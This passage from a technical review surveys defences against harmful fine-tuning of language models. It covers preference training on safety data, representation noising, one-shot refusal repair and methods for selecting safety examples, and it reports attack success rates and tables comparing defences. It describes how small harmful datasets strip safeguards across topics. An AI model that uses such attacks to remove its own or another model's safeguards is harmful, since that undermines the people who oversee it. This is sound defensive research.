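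$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where π₀ gives the probabilities from the model before training and π_θ those from the model during training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training separates the two answers. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers has no rejected answer to learn from.

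Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave the training requests to each model they were training and used its unsafe answers as the rejected ones. They kept only the requests that it answered unsafely, which left between 2,153 and 6,410 examples per model. Two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, wrote the preferred answers, given the plain request and an instruction to respond safely. Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies answers as safe or unsafe, checked these answers, and then the researchers reviewed them. The researchers used Mistral's answers where possible because Phi-3 mostly wrote one-line refusals.

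Training two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on the unseen topics and styles. In three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, while the smaller Qwen model kept improving steadily. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8B Llama model was safer than the 72B Qwen model.

To study variety, the researchers trained copies of the model on one, two, four or six topics. In a separate test, they used one, two, four, eight or 12 attack styles. The twelfth style is probably the original wording. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but the researchers didn't consider the effect significant. The number of examples had a stronger effect.

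This does not prove that one topic is enough. The comparison appears only in graphs, without a table of figures, and Llama-Guard agreed with human raters only 77.67% of the time, so small differences could easily be missed. The topics are also broad. "Violent crimes", for example, includes terrorism, bioterrorism and cruelty to animals. And all four models already had safety training on many subjects, so a set on one topic may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which is easier than restoring one that harmful fine-tuning has damaged.

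At cloud prices, the longest training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one, excluding hand labelling and testing. Over the whole project, safety tests ran for 1,029 hours, compared with 45 hours for training.

### Attacks on the weights

Safety examples that work against prompt attacks may do nothing against harmful fine-tuning, which, unlike a prompt attack, changes the model's weights. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on refusals of 10,000 harmful questions and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. A classifier scored the resulting answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). At the middle of three learning rates, the average score was 0.75 with the extra refusals and 0.73 without them. At the lowest learning rate, the extra refusals raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.75.

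Liu and colleagues got some protection by training on safety examples before the harmful fine-tuning, but only 10% of their fine-tuning data was harmful, while all of Rosati's was. So a large set of refusals may help when a customer's data is contaminated but fail against a deliberate attacker.

The practical parts of the Egida work carry over best, such as its method for building preference pairs, its separation of training and test topics, and the low price of a training run. A service provider could also collect unsafe answers from a customer's damaged model and use them as the rejected answers, although the Barcelona group didn't try this. Their finding that the number of examples matters more than the variety of topics is a reasonable starting assumption, but it needs testing with harmful fine-tuning.

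### How far damage spreads from one topic

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on topic variety in the attacker's data. They fine-tuned three models on four sets of ten harmful examples, one set at a time. One set covered five topics, and the other three covered one topic each. Before the attack, the success rate was 2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 40% for Beaver-7B and 64% for Mistral-7B.

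The table shows how many percentage points each set added. "Other topics" excludes test questions on the same topic as the training set.

| Topic of the ten examples | Llama, all topics | Llama, other topics | Beaver, all topics | Beaver, other topics | Mistral, all topics | Mistral, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five topics | 88.7 | – | 38.7 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Illegal activity | 75.3 | 60.8 | 38.7 | 34.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
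| Hate speech | 63.3 | 68.4 | 19.3 | 25.0 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| Physical harm | 55.3 | 52.9 | 30.7 | 38.8 | 18.7 | 20.5 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that single-topic sets do less damage than mixed sets. This was clearly true for Llama, but on Beaver the illegal-activity set did as much damage as the mixed set, and on Mistral two of the three single-topic sets did more. The test had only 50 questions, so each was worth 2 points, although the researchers averaged three training runs.

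The effect of using more harmful examples depended on the training method. When the researchers updated all of Llama's weights, 100 examples added 85.3 points and ten added 41.3. With LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, ten examples did slightly more damage than 100.

This spread between topics, like the earlier results from Yang and colleagues, suggests that refusals on different subjects depend on one shared tendency. If Llama had learned a separate refusal for each subject, ten examples about hate speech should have left its refusals about fraud and weapons intact.

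Protection may not spread across topics as well as harm does. An attacker can weaken the model's general tendency to refuse by training on any one topic, but a defence needs that tendency to survive training on whichever topic the attacker picks. A model trained on safety examples from a single topic could also learn to refuse only when it sees that topic's vocabulary. Models trained on harmful examples from one topic could similarly learn to comply only on that topic, but these models mostly didn't, perhaps because so much of their earlier training had taught them to comply with requests.

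### Defending some topics and attacking others

A direct test of transfer would build a defence on some harm categories and then fine-tune the model on harmful examples from others. Rosati and colleagues did this with representation noising, a defence for models whose weights the developer plans to release. It belongs to a family of methods called immunization, which change a model before release to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. The method minimises

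$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The weights α and β set the balance among the three terms. The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The second makes the model's internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The third lowers the probability of harmful answers. The defender therefore needs harmful answers as well as safe ones.

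The researchers withheld five BeaverTails categories from the defence, then attacked with 1,000 examples from those categories. At the middle learning rate, the undefended model's final harmfulness score was between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on the category. The defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.10, about as well as when the defence had covered the attacked categories.

Protection carried over much less well between datasets. In one experiment, the researchers compared harmful questions from BeaverTails with prompts that lead a model to write abuse. The scores below are again for the middle learning rate. They are comparable only within a column because a different classifier scored each attack.

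| Defence built on | Attack with harmful questions | Attack with abusive text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Harmful questions | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Abusive text | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Each kind of data helped a little against the other attack, but far less than matching data did. At the lowest learning rate, however, the defence built on harmful questions made the abusive-text attack more effective, with a score of 0.63 instead of 0.40. Someone protecting a medical or financial model must similarly choose between safety data from that field and general safety data. These results support including both, although the experiment's two datasets differ in task as well as subject.

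The defence also failed against a dataset that looks much more like BeaverTails. HEx-PHI contains 330 harmful questions in 11 categories, including some, such as malware, that BeaverTails lacks. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended model with 100 of these questions and harmful answers, its score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 when they used 100 BeaverTails examples. After they added the other 230 HEx-PHI questions to the defence, the score fell to 0.01.

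The new categories can't easily explain a failure this large, because the defence had worked on five unseen categories from BeaverTails. The questions also differed in source and formatting. A builder who counts only harm categories may therefore miss the kind of variety that matters most. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that even a minor shift in the data can make representation noising nearly useless.

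The method is fragile in other ways too. It failed at a higher learning rate, and after a second pass through 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of the three main learning rates. Its success also depended on the random seed. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests whether six other defences, including the one by Chen and colleagues, weaken as an attacker keeps training. Both its attack data and its test requests come from BeaverTails, so the experiment doesn't test whether protection carries over to a new source.

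Protection can also be uneven in guard models, which screen text for other models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, the attack success rate against a guard model called WildGuard rose by 30 points for malware and hacking but hardly changed for chemical and biological harms. A repair method eliminated successful attacks in 12 of 22 categories but left the rate for privacy at 10%. The paper suggests this was because the material used for the repair had too few prompts like those in the privacy category.

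### From a few hundred examples to one

Estimates of how many safety examples a model needs have fallen over time. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred made early Llama models considerably safer, but too many caused over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat with a single refusal and argued for using just one example.

Newer models gave similar results. After the models were trained on 100 harmful examples, one refusal example reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 95.5% to 0%, Mistral-7B's from 98.5% to 16.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 98.8% to 10.0%. The final rates for Mistral and Qwen are slightly below their rates before any harmful training, so the refusal restored their weak original safeguards and added little. Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 didn't prevent the recovery.

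A larger set can do much worse, as three experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat show.

| Safety examples | When the model trained on them | Result without them | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal (Zhang) | After 100 harmful examples | 95.2% attack success | 0.0% attack success |
| 1,000 safe answers (Gong) | After 10 harmful examples | 90% attack success | 64% attack success |
| 10,000 refusals (Rosati) | Before 1,000 harmful examples | 0.73 harmfulness | 0.75 harmfulness |

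The first and last rows differ largely because of timing. A single refusal can repair a model after an attack, but Zhang's experiment provides no evidence that it would protect a model in advance, so the result doesn't help a publisher of open weights.

The answers themselves may help explain why 1,000 safe answers repaired less than one refusal did, since timing can't. Zhang and colleagues generated their answers with the undamaged Llama model, while Gong and colleagues took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers written by other models. Gong's group also trained at a learning rate 50 times as high. In another of their tests, Llama had lost only a little safety after fine-tuning on mathematics, and training it on the 1,000 safe answers then raised the attack success rate from 10% to about 61%. Training on safe answers can evidently damage safeguards if the training is heavy enough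 or the answers don't suit the model.

Gong and colleagues' method, which uses 50 harmful prompts and no answers, worked better on Llama than 1,000 safe answers did. It moves the damaged model's internal representations of those prompts back towards the original model's, which reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 0%. On Mistral, the 1,000 safe answers worked better.

To explain why one refusal could be enough, Zhang and colleagues examined its gradient. In each layer the gradient is a matrix, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, separates it into directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The share carried by the *k* strongest directions is

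$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}.$$

Twenty directions accounted for 86% of the gradient from a single refusal in Llama 2, and for between 92% and 95% in three newer models. The researchers conclude that safety depends on a few directions, which one example can supply.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any short text would give a fairly concentrated gradient, whatever its subject. In the weight matrices that Zhang's group measured, the gradient of one example can't have more directions than the example has tokens. The overlap between a single refusal's gradient and the gradient of a whole safety set is better evidence that extra refusals add little.

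Zhang and colleagues chose the single example for their repair from 256 candidates in 11 harm categories, so a developer who copies their method still has to collect a modest safety set.

### The cost of too many refusals

In Zhang's experiments, adding more refusals after the first barely improved safety and noticeably reduced performance on the customer's task of writing database queries. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 70B Llama model began refusing more of them after about 2,000 training examples and refused over 20% at nearly 4,000. The other three models hardly changed.

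The researchers then trained two of the models on much larger sets. With 50,000 examples, the 8B Llama model refused up to 35% of the harmless requests in the main test and 70% in a harder one. The 72B Qwen model stayed stable even with 100,000. The extra examples came from other collections and had no topic labels, so the larger sets differed from Egida in more than size. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which would count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal.

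Adding ordinary data might prevent over-refusal, but it can also make the model less safe. The Barcelona group tried making general preference data 25%, 50% and 75% of the set. Every mixture produced a less safe model than dangerous requests alone, so they advise against mixing the two. However, LibraChemQA, the chemistry set described earlier, worked best with about one harmless example for every two harmful ones.

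The two findings are compatible. For the mixtures, the Barcelona group reported only attack success rates, which would not show any reduction in over-refusal. Their general data was also unrelated to the dangerous topics, whereas LibraChemQA paired banned compounds with legal ones. A builder worried about over-refusal should therefore add harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. The Barcelona result provides little evidence about rewritten general text, since their general data had no added safety wording.

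### Dividing 500 examples

The right number of categories depends mainly on how well protection spreads. Suppose that an example on a different topic is worth a fraction *t* of an example on the attacked topic. If a set of *N* examples has *n* on the attacked topic, its effective size against that attack is

$$e=n+t\,(N-n).$$

The table compares 500 examples spread evenly over five categories with 500 spread over 14.

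| Value of *t* | Five categories, covered topic | Five categories, uncovered topic | Fourteen categories, covered topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 460 | 450 | 454 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 250 | 268 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 50 | 82 |

When *t* is 0.9, the choice makes almost no difference. When it is 0.1, the narrower set is much stronger on its own five topics but much weaker on everything else. Nobody has measured *t* for harmful fine-tuning, and the formula assumes the 400th example is as useful as the first, which the results above contradict. If returns diminish quickly, covering more categories takes little protection away from the large ones, because they were already past the point where extra examples help.

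That is a reason to give every category a minimum number of examples and add the rest to the categories where the model is weakest. The table shows three ways to divide the examples.

| Plan | Five categories | Fourteen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 100 each | 36 in ten categories, 35 in four |
| Even split, with one harmless look-alike for every two harmful requests | About 67 harmful and 33 harmless in each | About 24 harmful and 12 harmless in each |
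| Minimum for all, rest to the weakest | 175 in the two weakest, 50 in the other three | 75 in the four weakest, 20 in the other ten |

BeaverTails puts weapons and drugs in one category, so splitting 500 examples evenly across its categories might leave only 18 about weapons. A builder who cares about weapons should subdivide that category or use the third plan. Five categories are a better choice when the model has a narrow job and the builder knows which subjects an attacker would want.

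Rosati's results with HEx-PHI are a reason to vary the source within each category as well. Thirty-six examples could come from three collections, 12 from each, and include both short questions and longer instructions. This shouldn't cost much more, since most of the public collections are free.

The total of 500 is only a starting point. A training run on a small model costs a few dollars, so a service provider can try 10, 50, 200 and 500 examples after the harmful training and stop when safety levels off or over-refusal begins to rise. A publisher of open weights can run the same trial with the safety examples placed before the harmful ones. If the largest set protects no better than the smallest, which Rosati's 10,000 refusals suggest is possible, the publisher should change the method of defence before paying for more examples.

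## Selecting the most useful examples from a larger pool

Public collections contain thousands of safety examples, so a developer who wants 500 must choose among them. The simplest method is to pick at random, and in 2025 four research groups looked for better methods. One group's method uses harm categories, while the other three measure how a model responds to each example, which may or may not reflect the example's subject.

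### Kind of answer and spread across harm categories

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, selected safety examples from a pool of 2,483 published by Bianchi and colleagues. They mixed these into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. The Alpaca data contained no deliberate attack, so the experiment measures how well the safety examples preserve the model's safety when the other data is harmless. The best choice of examples could differ when the fine-tuning data is harmful.

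A classifier sorted the pool into four types. The table paraphrases one example of each.

| Type | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | Outline how to steal from a coffee shop | Declines and suggests legal ways to get what you need |
| Harmful request, safe help | Research religions whose customs others find intolerable | Discusses controversial practices and urges respect |
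| Harmless request, refusal | Research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky | Says no, because robbery is illegal |
| Harmless request, help | Demonstrate how to cook something | Asks what the user would like to cook |

Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one type at a time and repeated this with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests consistently protected best, and the model stayed as helpful as before. Safe help with harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests both protected less, so neither the harmful request nor the refusal alone can explain the result.

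The cooking example is close to general text, but its poor result is weak evidence about the rewritten examples. The cooking example has no added safety wording, and 50 more ordinary answers could hardly change a model already training on 20,000 of them.

To test the effect of covering a range of subjects, Pham and colleagues had a language model label the pool by harm category, then drew the same number of examples from each category. They did this once with all types of answer and once with only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on a separate set of adversarial prompts. With no safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

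| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Balancing the categories lowered the rate by 4 points at 150 examples and by less than 2 points at every other size. Keeping only refusals lowered it by up to another 5.6 points. The kind of answer seems to matter somewhat more than the spread of subjects, but neither effect is certain, because the confidence intervals for random choice and the combined method overlap at every size except 150.

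The number of examples mattered far more than either. Going from 50 random examples to 250 lowered the rate by 36 points, and at 500 examples careful selection improved the rate by less than a point. A builder with plenty of examples could use more of them, but over-refusal also rose with the size of the set. Selection is therefore most useful when the set has to stay small to limit over-refusal.

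According to the paper's abstract, 0.05% additional data reduces harmfulness by 41%. That share of 20,000 would be ten examples, but the smallest set in the experiments had 50. The reduction matches a result with 100 examples, or 0.5%, so the abstract probably has a misplaced decimal point. That result comes from a single run of a related method, which did slightly worse with 150 examples.

If the pool has too few refusals, generating more is cheap. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace the harmful answers to about 3,000 BeaverTails requests with refusals, for about $0.70 in total. That is roughly $0.0002 per answer, compared with the $0.11 allowed in the earlier cost estimates, although it includes no human checks. Examples from this set protected models better than randomly chosen safe examples from BeaverTails, but the two sets had different requests as well as different answers.

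### Training a selector on simulated attacks

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, let a simulated attack decide which examples to keep. (They are a different group from Liu, Liang and colleagues, who developed CTRL/D2D.) Their method gives each example in the pool a score *w*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\gamma_i(w)=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

It then looks for the scores that solve

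$$\min_w\; f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big),\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta).$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the training loss on example *i*, so θ* is the model trained on the weighted pool. The function *h* is the loss on a set of harmful answers, and subtracting α∇*h* simulates an attack by moving the model a small step towards giving those answers. The function *f* is the loss on safe answers to the same requests. Good scores leave the model likely to answer safely even after the simulated attack.

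Solving this exactly takes too much computation, so the method approximates it one step at a time. It starts from a model trained on the pool for 200 steps. It takes one weighted training step on ten examples, then one harmful training step, and measures the loss on a safe answer. It then adjusts the scores, resets the model and repeats. In effect, an example's score rises when its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the safe answers.

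Liu, Mu and colleagues used the method to choose 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples and, separately, 2,500 of 5,018 examples from a collection of refusals. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on the chosen examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems. The harmful scores below are averages over five versions of the fine-tuning data, in which the share of harmful examples ranged from 0% to 30%.

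| Safety examples | Harmful score, BeaverTails | Harmful score, refusal collection | Safety training time, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 62.08 | 25.92 | 3.03 hours |
| Random choice | 65.12 | 29.52 | 1.32 hours |
| TaskVary | 76.72 | 29.28 | 1.36 hours |
| Pharmacist | 61.58 | 25.88 | 1.28 hours |

On BeaverTails, Pharmacist's average harmful score was 3.54 points lower than random choice's and 15.14 points lower than that of TaskVary, a rival method that picks the examples least like the customer's data. Most of the gap with TaskVary reflects TaskVary's poor result, which was 11.6 points worse than random choice's.

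The 3.54-point gain is small, and the model still gave harmful answers to more than 60% of requests. With 1,000 test requests, the margin of error on a single comparison is about 4 points by the formula given earlier. But the gain appeared at all five shares of harmful data and on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A bigger concern is that the method is sensitive to its settings. With a harmful share of 10%, random choice had a harmful score of 65.1. Pharmacist scored 61.3 when α was 0.1, but between 65.6 and 66.3 when α was 0.01, 0.5 or 5. It also did worse than random choice at three of the five training batch sizes tested. Liu, Mu and colleagues fixed the settings after seeing these results, so the reported gain may be larger than a builder would get on a new problem.

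Changing the pool had a much larger effect than selecting within it. Using the whole refusal collection gave an average harmful score 36 points lower than using all of BeaverTails, with fewer than half as many examples. The gap narrowed to 11 points when 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. A builder should therefore look for a better pool before trying to improve the selection method.

Selection also saves less time than it appears to. Safety training on the selected examples took 58% less time than training on the whole pool, but random choice saved almost as much because the saving comes from having fewer examples. Running the selector took another 3.87 hours, and each training run was about 1.7 hours shorter, so selection saves time overall only if the examples are used for at least three runs. Liu, Mu and colleagues published their chosen examples so that others could skip this step,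 but they made a new selection for each of the other models they tested.

They don't report what the chosen examples were about. The method doesn't use subject labels, but subject could still influence the scores through the 200 requests used as a reference. If none of those requests concerned weapons, little in the scoring would directly favour examples about weapons. The reference answers came from the refusal collection, so when the pool was BeaverTails, the method may have picked answers that resembled clear refusals. That would fit the results of Pham and colleagues, but checking it would require comparing the chosen examples with the rejected ones.

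Other methods apply similar ideas to the customer's data. According to Pham and colleagues, SEAL also solves a two-level problem, but it ranks the customer's examples and keeps the safer ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, drop the customer's examples with the largest gradients, which they found did the most damage. Their method needs no safety examples. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) favours customer data that is close to a safe reference set and far from a harmful one. The subjects in those reference sets could affect which ordinary examples a customer loses, which would matter to a security company.

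### Giving more weight to examples the model forgets

Chen and colleagues keep the whole safety set but change how often the model trains on each part of it. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, builds on their finding that harmful fine-tuning makes a model lose some safe answers more easily than others.

To find the fragile examples, they give a model its safety training and then fine-tune it on Alpaca with a harmful share of 10%. At intervals during this trial attack, they ask the model every request in the safety set and have a moderation model judge the answers. For example *i*, they count

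$$\mathrm{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\left(\mathrm{HS}_i^t>\mathrm{HS}_i^0\right),$$

where HS is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and the superscript 0 marks the answer before the attack. An example goes into the fragile group if the count is above zero, even if the model gave a harmful answer only once. All the others go into the robust group.

The real safety training then starts again from a model that hasn't had any. At each step, a sampler chooses one of the two groups, with probabilities *q* that change as training proceeds. After the model trains on a batch from group *i*, the sampler updates that group's probability:

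$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta f_i/q_i}}{Z}.$$

The term *f*ᵢ is the model's loss on the group, η sets the speed of the change, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose both groups start at 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the sampler picks the fragile group and the loss is 0.8, its probability rises to about 0.54. If it picks the robust group and the loss is 0.2, that group's probability rises only to 0.51. Over many steps, the sampler picks the group with the higher loss more often.

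The method also trains the model to answer safely even when its weights change. Before computing the loss, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most damages the answers in the current group. Training begins without these shifts and introduces them gradually.

Across four customer tasks in which 10% of the data was harmful, the average harmful score fell from 34.5 with ordinary safety training to 24.8. Chen and colleagues also tested modified versions of the method on one of the tasks, labelling the sentiment of sentences.

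| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 |
| Complete method | 20.0 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
| No groups | 26.4 |
| Groups sampled in inverse proportion to their size | 28.6 |
| Fragile group only | 29.3 |
| Robust group only | 34.0 |

Removing the groups raised the score from 20.0 to 26.4, so they account for about half of the improvement. Training on only the fragile examples worked better than training on only the robust ones, but worse than training on all the examples without groups. Sampling the smaller group more often by a fixed amount was also worse than having no groups. Discarding the robust examples or duplicating the fragile ones therefore doesn't give the same benefit.

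It is unknown whether the fragile group corresponds to particular topics. Chen and colleagues say that fragile examples are often of underrepresented kinds, but they don't break the group down by harm category. Groups found with Llama 2 also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, lowering its harmful score from 33.1 to 22.1. So something about the examples themselves probably makes them fragile, but it could just as easily be the wording of the request or the style of the answer as the subject.

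BeaverTails examples carry category labels, so a builder can check this by calculating the share of each category that falls into the fragile group. If 60% of the malware examples but only 10% of the hate speech examples were fragile, the builder would know to add more malware examples. If the shares were similar, adding examples by topic would probably not help. The count requires nothing beyond the trial attack, and the weighted training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training.

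According to *DataRx* (2026), a related method called UnsafeChain finds a model's weak points without an attack. It selects prompts that consistently draw unsafe answers from the model and pairs them with corrected answers. Because it also selects prompts by the model's behaviour, any concentration on a subject would be a by-product.

### Similarity to the customer's data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safeguards last longer when the original safety data is unlike the data used later. To measure similarity, they ran each example through a model with no safety training and recorded its internal representation at the last token of the answer, *f*(*x*). The similarity between a safety example *x* and a customer's dataset *T* is the average cosine between their representations:

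$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\frac{f(x)\cdot f(z)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(z)\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The pool contained 7,774 BeaverTails requests with answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each customer dataset, the researchers selected the examples most similar to it, the examples least similar to it and a random set, with either 1,000 or 5,000 examples in each.

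Four models received safety training on these sets and were then fine-tuned on one of four datasets. Two of the datasets were meant to do damage. One contained 100 harmful examples and the other 100 harmless list-style examples. The other two datasets were Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat messages with summaries. The paper's headline figure comes from fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on SAMSum. The model's harmful score afterward was 80.3 when its safety training had used the 5,000 most similar examples, 76.3 with random examples and 70.0 with the least similar ones.

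In 31 of 32 comparisons, covering every model, dataset and set size, the least similar examples gave a lower harmful score than the most similar ones. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples and the harmful dataset. On average, the least similar examples gave a score 6 points lower than the most similar ones and 4 points lower than randomly chosen ones. Single comparisons are unreliable because the test had only about 300 requests, which gives a margin of error of around 8 points, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

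The larger sets probably understate the effect. Two sets of 5,000 drawn from opposite ends of a pool of 7,774 must share 2,226 examples.

The published scores also suggest that a safer starting point, rather than durability, could explain the difference. In three of the four models, the least similar examples had already produced a safer model before any training on customer data. The table gives the gap between the most and least similar sets, averaged over both set sizes and all four datasets.

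| Model | Gap in harmful score before customer's data | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Only Llama-2-7B started without a gap, and its later gap was the smallest. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the least similar examples being better safety data in general, perhaps because they are more varied. An expanded version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that similarity scores are tightly clustered in the most similar sets and more spread out in the least similar ones.

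The measure doesn't isolate subject matter either. When Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by their internal representations, the groups corresponded to types of question, such as requests for lists. A safety example could therefore count as similar to the customer's data because its answer is a numbered list, even if its subject is unrelated. Hsiung and colleagues also acknowledge in the expanded version that representations from another layer might give different results.

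The rule also doesn't work on every pool. Liu, Mu and colleagues tested the same rule, which they called TaskVary. It did no better than random choice on the refusal collection, and 11.6 points worse than random choice on BeaverTails with its original answers. Hsiung's group had replaced those answers with consistent ones from a single safety-trained model. In an uneven pool, the examples least like the customer's data may include many odd or poorly written ones, so anyone who wants to try the rule should clean the pool first.

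### Should safety examples resemble the customer's data?

Some defences do the opposite and make safety examples resemble the customer's data. The 2025 version of D2D rewrites texts from the fine-tuning set, so its safety examples largely keep the tone and format of the task. The survey by Huang and colleagues also cites a defence that copies the customer's layout and prompting style.

These approaches mostly apply at different stages, so both could be right. Hsiung's group chose examples for the original safety training, which the customer's data then partly overwrites. The overwriting may do more damage if the model represents the two kinds of data similarly internally. Safety examples used during fine-tuning instead have to counteract harmful examples in the same training run. Matching their format to the customer's task could help, because otherwise the model may learn to answer safely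 only when a request doesn't look like that task.

Hsiung and colleagues tested safety examples in both original training and fine-tuning. Mixing ready-made safety examples into SAMSum at 3% of the data reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 35.7 to 2.0 when its original training included the 5,000 examples least similar to the task, and from 39.0 to 4.3 when it included the 5,000 most similar. Adding safety examples during fine-tuning made about ten times as much difference as the choice of original examples. But the researchers didn't vary how closely the added examples matched the task, so the experiment doesn't test D2D's approach.

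There may still be a conflict before fine-tuning, because Liu, Liang and colleagues also used rewritten text at that point. Their published results can't resolve it because the safety rates may come from the earlier version of the method, which took its texts from outside the fine-tuning set. A proper test would compare matching and non-matching examples at each stage, with the same subjects and the same kind of answer.

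For now, the least-similar rule is practical only for some providers. Developers usually don't know what fine-tuning data customers will upload later, and publishers of open weights never do. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep several models with different safety training and give each customer the one whose safety data is least like the customer's fine-tuning data. They also recommend keeping safety data private, since an attacker who had it could build a similar dataset.

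### Keeping rare subjects in the set

Balanced sampling by harm category is the only one of these methods that guarantees every category is included. A selector that ignores categories could remove nearly all the examples on a rare subject without noticeably changing the average harmful score. Pharmacist kept 43% of its BeaverTails pool. If that pool had contained 60 examples about weapons, selecting without regard to subject would have kept about 26 of them, but a method that happened to score them low might have kept five.

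Setting the minimum per category suggested earlier, then ranking the examples within each category, would prevent this. Nobody has tested this combination, but it needs only category labels, which a language model can supply. For a small set, the easiest place to start is choosing refusals of harmful requests and balancing the categories, because this doesn't require a trial attack or knowledge of the customer's data.

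Any selection method also needs to be compared with several random draws. When Pham and colleagues averaged ten draws of 150 examples, the confidence interval on the attack success rate was still ±3.7 points. If a selected set is compared with only one random set, the selection method could easily look effective just because that random set happened to be a poor one.

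## Testing whether the protection holds

A builder who has selected a safety set still has to test it against harmful fine-tuning. Published scores can't replace that test, because the same defence can do well in one paper and badly in another.

### Two defences in two papers

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing defences, Lisa and Booster, and its own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two defences against its own method, which uses a "refusal teacher". The table compares harmful scores, including those for school mathematics, a task used in both papers.

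| Defence | *Safety Anchor*, average of four tasks | *Safety Anchor*, mathematics | Ham and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.70 | 71.1 | 16.2 |
| Lisa | 52.45 | 40.4 | 5.3 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 71.5 | 5.9 |
| SBR | 5.68 | 5.6 | – |
| Refusal teacher | – | – | 1.0 |

Both groups trained on 1,000 mathematics and harmful examples, took the harmful ones from BeaverTails, and judged responses with a BeaverTails moderation model. But Ham and colleagues used a different version of Llama 3 and first gave it safety training on 10,000 examples. Even the undefended models' scores differed by 55 points.

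The harmful share can also reverse the ranking. These are Ham and colleagues' scores on the mathematics task.

| Harmful share | No defence | Lisa | Booster | Refusal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 25.9 | 65.1 | 0.6 |
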